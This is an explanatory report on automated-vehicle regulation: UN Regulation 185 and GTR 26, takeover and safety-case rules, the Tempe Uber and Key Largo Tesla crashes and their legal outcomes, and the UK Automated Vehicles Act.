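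GTR 26 has no such waiting period. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a GTR is established once the forum endorses it by vote. Each party must then start a process to adopt some or all of it into national rules, and a party that finds it cannot do so explains why in writing. GTR 26 is therefore already established, but it does not bind manufacturers by itself. Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, would bind them.

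The United States seems to be moving slowly. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that summarises regulators' papers. UN experts met in Sydney in October to discuss amendments to both texts, more than three months before the deadline for objecting to Regulation 185.

### Features with and without a fallback user

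Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Like J3016, it classifies features of the system rather than the vehicle. ADSF-1 features need a fallback user, as at Level 3, while ADSF-2 features work without one, as at Levels 4 and 5.

These categories are not risk classes in the sense of ISO 26262. A parcel van at 25 km/h and a 40-tonne lorry at 80 km/h could both run on ADSF-2 features, and both would face the same general safety requirement, regardless of how much damage each could do. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked for validation requirements "scaled appropriately using a risk-based approach" that would recognise how different the applications are. A maker can account for the difference in its own analysis, but the regulation does not fix the amount of evidence in advance as an ASIL does.

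The categories do change who performs certain tasks. The system must have a strategy for detecting and responding to a police officer's signal to pull over. According to a British proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an ADSF-1 feature may do this by passing control to the fallback user. Manufacturers may also rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive.

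Remote intervention raises the question of who the backup is when a vehicle has no fallback user. In a paper for the Sydney meeting, the UK sorted remote support into four kinds:

- **Remote termination** disables an automated feature until somebody lifts the block.
- **Remote fleet management** means observing vehicles without driving them.
- **Remote assistance** gives the system information while it continues to drive.
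- **Remote driving** means that a remote operator performs the driving task.

In the first three, the machine remains the driver whenever the car is moving under automation, and in the fourth a person drives from somewhere else. The UK suggested agreeing on the terms first. According to GlobalAutoRegs, new requirements might follow, for instance on how a vehicle must behave when expected remote support does not arrive. Such a requirement seems overdue, since a system designed to request advice cannot fully serve as its own backup.

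### From takeover request to readiness check

Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h with an ADSF-1 feature while its fallback user watches a film on the dashboard screen, and the feature cannot operate in the roadworks ahead.

According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the January 2026 draft of the GTR required the automated driving system to assess continuously whether the fallback user was awake and correctly seated. The Alliance supported the principle but wanted the terms defined more precisely. It took "correctly seated" to mean not reclined and not too far from the controls. It also pointed out that cameras perform unevenly in changing light and through glasses, and that several US states restrict the collection of biometric data such as gaze tracking.

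The system may give the fallback user advance notice before it starts what the UN texts call a deactivation procedure. During this procedure, it checks whether the user is "suitably engaged", partly by where the user is looking. Guidance papers from spring 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, divide the relevant area into the windscreen, mirrors, side windows and instruments. Depending on the situation, a look at one of these zones may be enough.

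Somebody can glance at the windscreen without taking anything in. For this reason, a group consisting of Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter handover rules at the October meeting. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises them, the group would:

- require the user to be physically able to operate the controls, in place of the present test of contact with the steering wheel;
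- require the user to have shown an appropriate response to the handover;
- suspend the film, and any other activity that the car permits only during automated driving, as soon as the procedure starts;
- have the system give up control gradually, and take it back if the person is not driving safely.

The second proposal comes closest to what Fitts and his colleagues asked for, that a person taking over should already understand the situation. But it still tests only the person's response, and someone can brake correctly for the roadworks without having noticed the motorcycle alongside.

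The group also found that the text does not clearly define when a handover begins, and proposed that advance notice should not count as the start. This affects who is responsible, because the system is supposed to keep the vehicle under safe control until the handover finishes. If the car hits a traffic cone around the time of a handover, investigators will want to know whether the handover had started and how far it had got.

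### When nobody responds

If the user watching the film has fallen asleep, the car must reach a safe state, which the UN texts call a mitigated risk condition. A British paper lists failed handovers, collisions, faults, remote termination and leaving the operational design domain among the reasons for going to that state. Its open questions include how to define this condition and what has to happen after the car has stopped. The proposals by Canada and the others would make the sequence explicit. If the user is still not suitably engaged when the available time expires, the system would end the handover, go to the safe state and notify the user of the reason.

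According to SAE, automated driving features with a fallback user (ADSF-1) and without one (ADSF-2) must both aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location, in compliance with traffic rules, after leaving the operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records the proposal in which SAE took this position, objecting to a draft that allowed a lower standard for ADSF-2. On SAE's reading, an ADSF-1 car needs much the same fallback as an ADSF-2 car, and the user's main role is to take over so that the car doesn't have to use it. This agrees with Becker and his colleagues, who did not treat the fallback user as a reason to lower the risk class at Level 3.

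According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters recommended in April 2026 leaving out an explanation of how the two kinds of feature might differ in reaching a safe state, because the group had not fully explored the differences. Stopping is not always safe. The occupants of a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway at night are in serious danger.

### The competent and careful driver

Both kinds of feature must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the January draft described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. It does not require perfection, since even a careful driver may hit a child who runs out from behind a van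 a few metres ahead.

Regulation 157 specifies this imaginary driver's reaction times and braking for a few motorway situations, such as another car cutting in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g within a further 0.6 seconds. From 60 km/h, the driver stops in about 42 metres. The system must avoid any crash that this driver could have avoided.

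No comparable model covers every road and situation that a maker might choose under Regulation 185. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft did not define the baseline or specify how a maker would show equivalence. It quoted NHTSA's admission that the "data, methods, and metrics" for such standards do not yet exist. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests cars, likewise called the comparison foundational as a concept but insufficient without objective criteria.

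The Alliance wanted to rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk, a standard familiar from US law, while Consumer Reports wanted criteria that let makers certify compliance and let NHTSA check it. The Alliance's alternative does not look any easier to measure. As Consumer Reports notes, US findings of unreasonable risk mostly come from NHTSA's powers over defects and non-compliance, and the agency investigates defects once vehicles are on the road. That is late for a robotaxi fleet, whose vehicles all run the same software and so share any mistake in it.

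The January draft also required that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance called this unachievable, citing blocked sensors, other people's unpredictable behaviour and the physics of stopping. A later SAE proposal for the guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, interprets the clause more practically. If the vehicle collides during the maker's road tests or the authority's tests, the maker analyses the root cause. If the system contributed, the maker must show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.

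### The safety case

The benchmark is hard to turn into a test, so the UN texts rely mainly on the manufacturer's own safety argument. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity".

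A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A maker might claim that its car stops for pedestrians at unlit crossings. The argument would be that the sensors detect a person far enough away for the brakes to stop the car in time. The evidence could include simulated crossings, track tests with dummies and records from night driving on public roads. The maker would also need evidence that the simulation's results match reality. The case for each feature also relies on the company's safety management system, its standing procedures for finding hazards, handling changes and learning from incidents.

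It is hard to know when the evidence is enough. Guidance proposed by the European Commission, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would base the assessment of coverage on the operating environment, the driving skills required, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, though none of these can document coverage alone. For tests of how users respond to a takeover, a revision removed references to user numbers and statistical methods and added a request that makers explain their choice of scenarios. Another part would have makers run tests with users who resemble the expected public, not only with engineers. The Alliance argued that without benchmarks of sufficiency, the duty to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations creates an infinite test space. That is a fair description of public roads, and the regulators have in effect asked each maker to say where it stopped testing and why.

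Under Regulation 185, a national approval authority assesses the safety case and may run confirmatory tests, so the quality of the check depends on that authority's competence. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements also apply to authorities in countries that accept another country's approval, and the UK replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. One country's assessors may therefore be the only officials who examine a car in detail before it drives in dozens of countries.

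The assessors may also find gaps in their instructions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British review of Regulation 185 in September 2026 found requirements with no matching assessment provision, and vice versa.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports warned that without independent assessment a safety case could become a self-attestation that nobody reviews. The Alliance objected to approval before sale and said that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft proposes. If that is right, it is a reason against relying on national authorities anywhere, including those that already approve vehicle types.

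The Alliance also asked who would be responsible if an independent reviewer approved a safety case and a safety problem emerged later. A similar question arises when one company builds the driving system and another builds the car. The UK and its approval authority have considered letting suppliers get an automated driving system approved as a separate unit, as lamp and tyre makers do. Suppliers would then avoid repeated assessments for each vehicle model. But the UK paper lists difficulties including unclear legal responsibility and the risk that one company withholds information from the other, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

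### Reports from the road and a record of who was driving

The rules require makers to keep checking the predictions in their safety cases once the vehicles are in use. In the January draft, makers had to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, report significant and critical events within a short period, and report periodically on broader trends. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation thought the thresholds too low, because someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as having needed medical attention, and a minor knock that disables a sensor might count as serious if the car needs a tow.

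Crashes are rare, so authorities also want earlier signs of trouble. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a European Commission study tested several indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 in telling crashes from normal driving, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision, meaning how soon the vehicles would meet if neither changed speed, scored 0.832. The records come from SHRP2, a US study of people driving their own cars. But automated vehicles may crash in ways that an unsafe following distance does not reveal.

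Event counts also need to be compared with the distance travelled. Ten collisions are alarming over 100,000 kilometres but reassuring over 100 million. Consumer Reports therefore asked that any US reporting scheme include the distance travelled with the system engaged and state whether remote assistance was in use.

A separate device records whether a person or the system was driving. Recommendations that UN experts prepared before the vote, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV Session 17*, would have it log the time whenever a feature switched on or off, the vehicle left its operational design domain or a fallback began. Around a collision, it would also save movement and sensor data. The Alliance complained that the draft GTR gave "authorized entities" access to the data without defining them. National law still decides who is liable, but any such decision needs to start from this record.

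People outside the car have no access to the recorder. Japan has proposed front and rear lamps that stay lit while the system is driving, partly so that police can tell whether the person behind the wheel is allowed to look at a phone. In surveys in Japan, the UK, the US and Germany, about 70 per cent of respondents supported some such outward sign, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### When one learned model does all the driving

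The SAE levels and the ADSF categories depend on the help a system needs from a person, whether it follows hand-written rules or runs on a neural network. Safety cases suit learned systems better than the older practice of tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, because with one a maker can argue from test results.

Some developers now use a single "end-to-end" model for everything from perception to decision-making. In a paper for the October meeting, Japan said such models can respond more flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. It also said that engineers have limited insight into the model's decisions, may not be able to reproduce its behaviour, and struggle to find the root cause of an accident. The last difficulty affects the rules directly, because they rely on root cause analysis to correct the system after a test collision. Retraining an end-to-end model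 may stop the behaviour without anyone learning what caused it.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed identifying the issues first, then considering requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then amending the text. The forum also has separate proposals on AI in general.

### The European Union and China

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) predates UN Regulation 185 and sets procedures for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The Commission amended several of its definitions in 2026, including the one for automated valet parking, where a car finds its own space in a car park. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval system soon after adoption, and makers of vehicles at Level 3 and above would then need approval under it.

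China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, the same day as the UN notice. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) reports that it covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, excludes automatic parking, and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If a Level 3 fallback user fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes while bringing the vehicle to a safe state, which reduces the danger of stopping in the middle of a motorway. At the UN in January, China's representative said the national rules were based on the GTR draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

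China has a separate mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, in force from 1 January 2027. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) lists requirements for functions, data recording, safety and user training. The training is sensible because an ordinary driving test doesn't examine the job of staying responsible for a car that mostly steers itself.

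## The Tempe and Key Largo crashes: what happens when a human is left to monitor

In two fatal crashes in the United States, a person was responsible for monitoring the car's automation. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, that person was a paid operator in an Uber prototype intended to become driverless. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, he was a customer using Tesla's driver assistance. Investigators and lawyers reconstructed both crashes almost second by second, and the two states' legal systems then divided responsibility very differently.

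### Tempe: the last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was travelling at 72 km/h with one employee in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car hit her at 63 km/h and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's output from the moment it first detected her:

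| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
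| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors worked and the system reported no fault. But each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crossing only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

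ISO 21448 addresses this kind of hazard, and Uber could have foreseen it. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to expect people crossing in the middle of a block, but it had not designed the software to account for them.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for the next second. Uber had programmed this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The pause applied whenever avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car didn't signal to her that the pause had begun. Afterwards the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the crash. Otherwise it slowed gently and sounded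 an alert, which in this case came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The design gave up the benefit of hitting somebody more slowly. It also limited how quickly braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its own maximum braking, which was longer than it had left. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, and let the car brake to soften an impact.

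The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so those figures are probably optimistic. However, a British test centre that repeated the scene on a track with a dummy also found that the standard car avoided the collision or slowed down a lot.

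### The operator and the company

Because the Volvo's systems were off and Uber's were limited, an emergency stop depended on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Uber's rules required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Footage from inside the car shows that she spent 34 per cent of the time it was moving looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times, the last time six seconds before impact. She looked up about a second before the crash and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that avoided a collision.

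Vasquez's lawyers later gave a different account, saying she was reading a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another (Newsday, 2023). On either account, she was not watching the road.

Until autumn 2017, a few months before the crash, Uber tested with two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then moved the logging to a tablet and cut the crew to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person could have spotted a hazard, and would also have discouraged the operator from watching television.

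Uber could have caught Vasquez remotely, because its cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 people breaking the rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

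The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings do not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages.

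Only the operator faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor decided in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that the police look further into Vasquez's conduct, Fortune (2019) reports. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit for $4 billion the same year, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court. Her lawyer answered that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

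*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a comment in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It classifies the car as Level 3, while the NTSB classifies it as Level 4, based on what Uber intended. Uber's operating rules required Vasquez to watch the whole time, so neither label describes her job.

### Key Largo: a driver with one hand on the wheel

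On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a rural, mostly unlit two-lane road. The car was running Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers within the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Autopilot limited the speed to 72 km/h on that kind of road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator, and the car reached 100 km/h. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe hit two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

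The facts come mostly from a pre-trial ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound a warning about any of them. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, with only a visual alert. About a minute earlier, a message on the display had warned that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled emergency braking.

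McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the final drive he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of the feature. According to the owner's manual, the steering function was for motorways and other limited-access roads, but the car let him switch it on elsewhere.

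McGee testified that he knew it was his job to drive and to stop at signs. According to the plaintiffs, he also believed that Autopilot would stop the car for a parked vehicle. A driver can know that he is responsible and still misjudge what the car will do, and the warnings Tesla relied on dealt better with the driver's responsibility than with what the car would do.

### How the jury divided fault and money

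On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, assigning 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, were $129 million (Express Tribune, 2025). McGee was not a defendant and does not pay his share, so the compensatory award against Tesla is about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish, bringing the total to about $243 million.

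The plaintiffs had argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it was not meant for, checked the driver's attention only through hands on the wheel, and applied emergency braking only for obstacles in the car's own lane. In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car in the world could have prevented it in 2019. It added that liability would discourage makers from offering safety features, since a feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers" while protecting many others. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups, makes the same case and adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

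Tesla has a fair point about causation. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and people without Autopilot also drop phones and run that stop sign. The plaintiffs' own expert conceded that nobody could know whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot. Tesla's argument about the state of the art is weaker. Its lawyers wrote that the plaintiffs' experts never identified a comparable 2019 car with all three features they wanted. But Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, had two of them: it worked only on mapped motorways, and it used a camera to check that the driver was facing the road. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had also asked six makers of Level 2 systems to find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged.

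Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July those states' attorneys general asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award.

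The limit depends on which award is multiplied by three. Three times Tesla's own share is about $128 million, which would reduce the total to roughly $170 million. Three times the whole $129 million is $387 million, which would leave the jury's $200 million untouched. The two sides had also made a pre-trial agreement about such a limit but, according to Michigan Public (2025), they read it in these two different ways.

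The victims' side responded in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and had misled McGee about its safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). In the latest step, reported on 9 November 2026 in Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026), Tesla again urged the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash.

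### Experiments on watching and taking over

Vasquez and McGee both broke rules they knew, but the research does not support blaming the crashes on bad driving alone. Fitts and his colleagues warned that people monitor machines badly. The studies of industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation that the NTSB reviewed support this warning, and the problem is worse when failures are rare.

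Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) measured this on the road in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. They lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them driving. Ten had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which both steers and controls speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as they had been at the start. Once used to it, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The trial compared the same people with and without automation, so it partly answers Tesla's point that drivers are distracted anyway. But ten volunteers is a small sample, and a driver with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road.

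Drivers also need time to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to intervene, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a device or looking at something else. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if they had already practised a takeover, or if the warning was a sound or vibration instead of only a light.

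Urgency explains much of that spread. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when nothing dangerous was happening, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 63 to 857 metres in that time. The slowest driver took more than twice the ten seconds that the UN rule for automated lane keeping allows.

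Most takeover experiments also begin with a warning. Vasquez got hers 0.2 seconds before impact, and McGee could not see his visual alert from where he was looking. People supervising Level 2 systems and test cars have to notice problems without any prompt, which is harder than the task these averages measure.

### Does the blame land on the nearest human?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on a human who had only limited control over it. She calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts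 focused on the operators and pilots.

Tempe only partly fits Elish's argument, which requires the human to have had little control. By the NTSB's estimate, Vasquez, the operator, had enough time to prevent the crash, and her guilt is real. But it seems wrong that only her conduct led to a criminal conviction. The company decided to remove the second operator, disable the Volvo's braking and leave the recordings unwatched, which made it likely that some operator would eventually be looking at a phone at the wrong moment.

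The Key Largo verdict only partly fits Elish's argument. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee, the nearest human, as Elish would expect, but Tesla was held liable for the whole $243 million. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the verdict as a warning that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries. If Tesla wins its appeal on its main argument, however, McGee will bear all the fault.

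The difference probably owes more to the kind of proceeding than to the facts. A criminal court asks what one person did at one moment, which makes it hard to consider a design decision made months earlier. A civil plaintiff has a strong reason to pursue a party that can pay, rather than only the driver. In the California case that Newsday mentions, prosecutors likewise charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. In this small sample, the moral crumple zone describes criminal cases better than civil suits for damages.

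### Can a car supervise its supervisor?

Defenders of supervised automation can say that both crashes happened because nothing effective was checking on the human. Uber's changes after Tempe follow that reasoning. It brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that detects when the operator has looked away for several seconds, immediately alerts them, and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the camera "begin" to address the problem. The evidence supported little more than that, because Uber was by then testing only on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h.

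By Tesla's account, McGee was holding the wheel with one hand while he searched for the phone with the other. A check that detects only hands on the wheel cannot distinguish him from an attentive driver. A camera can, but this helps only if the system then responds when the driver is inattentive. McGee's 23 strikeouts show how little detection achieves when a driver can cancel the consequence by shifting into park and out again. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen these controls, after NHTSA found that they might not be enough to prevent misuse.

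Attention reminders change drivers' behaviour. In a 2024 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, followed 14 people driving Teslas for about a month each. Over more than 19,000 km on Autopilot, the cars issued 3,858 reminders. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and after the first week far fewer reminders escalated to a stronger warning. But the drivers had partly learned the timing of the reminders. They nudged the wheel in time and, as the weeks passed, spent more of the time around the reminders looking away or doing something else. Nudging the wheel would be less likely to work with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes.

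A driver-monitoring camera would still measure only where the driver is looking. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, until it drove towards a stationary object that it would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the experimenters had explained the system's limits to some of them, but 21 of the 76 still crashed. A camera would have classed those 21 as attentive, because they had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it.

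## The UK Automated Vehicles Act: moving responsibility from driver to company

The operator in Tempe and the driver in Key Largo both had a duty to watch the road, but neither did. British law is about to release some drivers from that duty. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a company will answer for the driving while an authorised car drives itself, and the person in the driving seat will commit no offence because of how the car drives. The Act covers England, Wales and Scotland and follows a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on law reform. Ministers have so far brought only parts of it into force.

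The Act attaches duties to roles, and the government's authorisation for a car determines which roles apply. Unlike ISO 26262, the Act has no risk classes.

### The self-driving test

To be authorised, a car must satisfy the "self-driving test". Its maker must intend one of its features to drive the car autonomously, and the feature must be able to do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A system that needs someone to watch it therefore fails, however well it drives. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for either. A traffic infraction is anything that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge if a person had been driving.

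The SAE levels depend on what the maker intended. Under the Act, the Secretary of State for Transport must also be satisfied that the car can do what the maker intended, and authorises it only for particular places and conditions, which might be just motorways in daylight. For each feature, the authorisation specifies those limits, how the feature switches on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge". The user-in-charge distinction resembles the UN's division between features with and without a fallback user. The UN regulation, if adopted, would govern the car's technical approval, which is a separate step from authorisation.

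As under the UN rules, a company can instead sell its system as driver assistance, though a civil court may still find the company partly at fault, as the Miami jury did with Tesla. The government has at least restricted how such a company may describe its product. From 7 January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026), only authorised vehicles may be marketed with terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous", and offenders face up to two years in prison. "Autopilot" is not on the list, but a prosecutor might try a wider offence in the Act, which covers marketing likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself.

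### The company, the user and the operator

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its maker or the developer of its software. This company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. The Act makes no distinction between hand-written and learned software, but the duty is harder to meet with a learned driving model because retraining it to fix one mistake can change how it drives in other situations.

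The user-in-charge is a person who sits where they could take control while a feature that needs such a person is driving. Speeding, running a red light and dangerous driving are then not the user's offences. For other purposes the law still treats the user as the driver, so the user needs a licence and must be fit to drive. The user also keeps several specific duties:

- **Condition of the car:** a user who engages the feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state commits a new offence, which carries up to life imprisonment if somebody dies.
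- **Staying in the seat:** a user who climbs into the back remains the driver in law, and commits an offence because nobody can then take control.
- **Tolls and parking:** the user answers for unpaid tolls and, after choosing to leave the car, for where it is standing.
- **Tampering:** the immunity lapses if the user has interfered with the equipment so that the feature works outside its permitted places and conditions.

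Journeys without a user-in-charge, such as robotaxi rides, need a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the way. The self-driving entity answers for a robotaxi that runs a red light, while the operator answers for one that stalls on a level crossing without anyone in the control room noticing. The Act does not seem to prevent one company from holding both roles. The operator can be a company, whereas the international code for autonomous ships keeps a human master responsible.

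### One journey under the two Acts

Suppose the 2024 Act is fully in force and Anna is travelling by car from York to London. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018) determines who pays if the car injures somebody while driving itself. The 20 seconds in the table is an assumption because the government has not yet set the takeover time.

| Time | Event | Who answers for the driving | Who pays an injured stranger first | Who can face a driving charge |
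|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Anna drives through town | Anna | her insurer, if she was at fault | Anna |
| 08:00 | she engages the motorway feature | the company | her insurer, whoever was at fault | nobody |
| 09:00:00 | the car asks her to take over within 20 seconds | the company | her insurer, whoever was at fault | nobody |
| 09:00:20 | the time runs out, and Anna is asleep | Anna | her insurer | Anna |
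| 09:01 | the car stops in its lane and a motorcyclist hits it | Anna, or the company if the car stopped in a way its authorisation forbids | her insurer | Anna, with the same exception |

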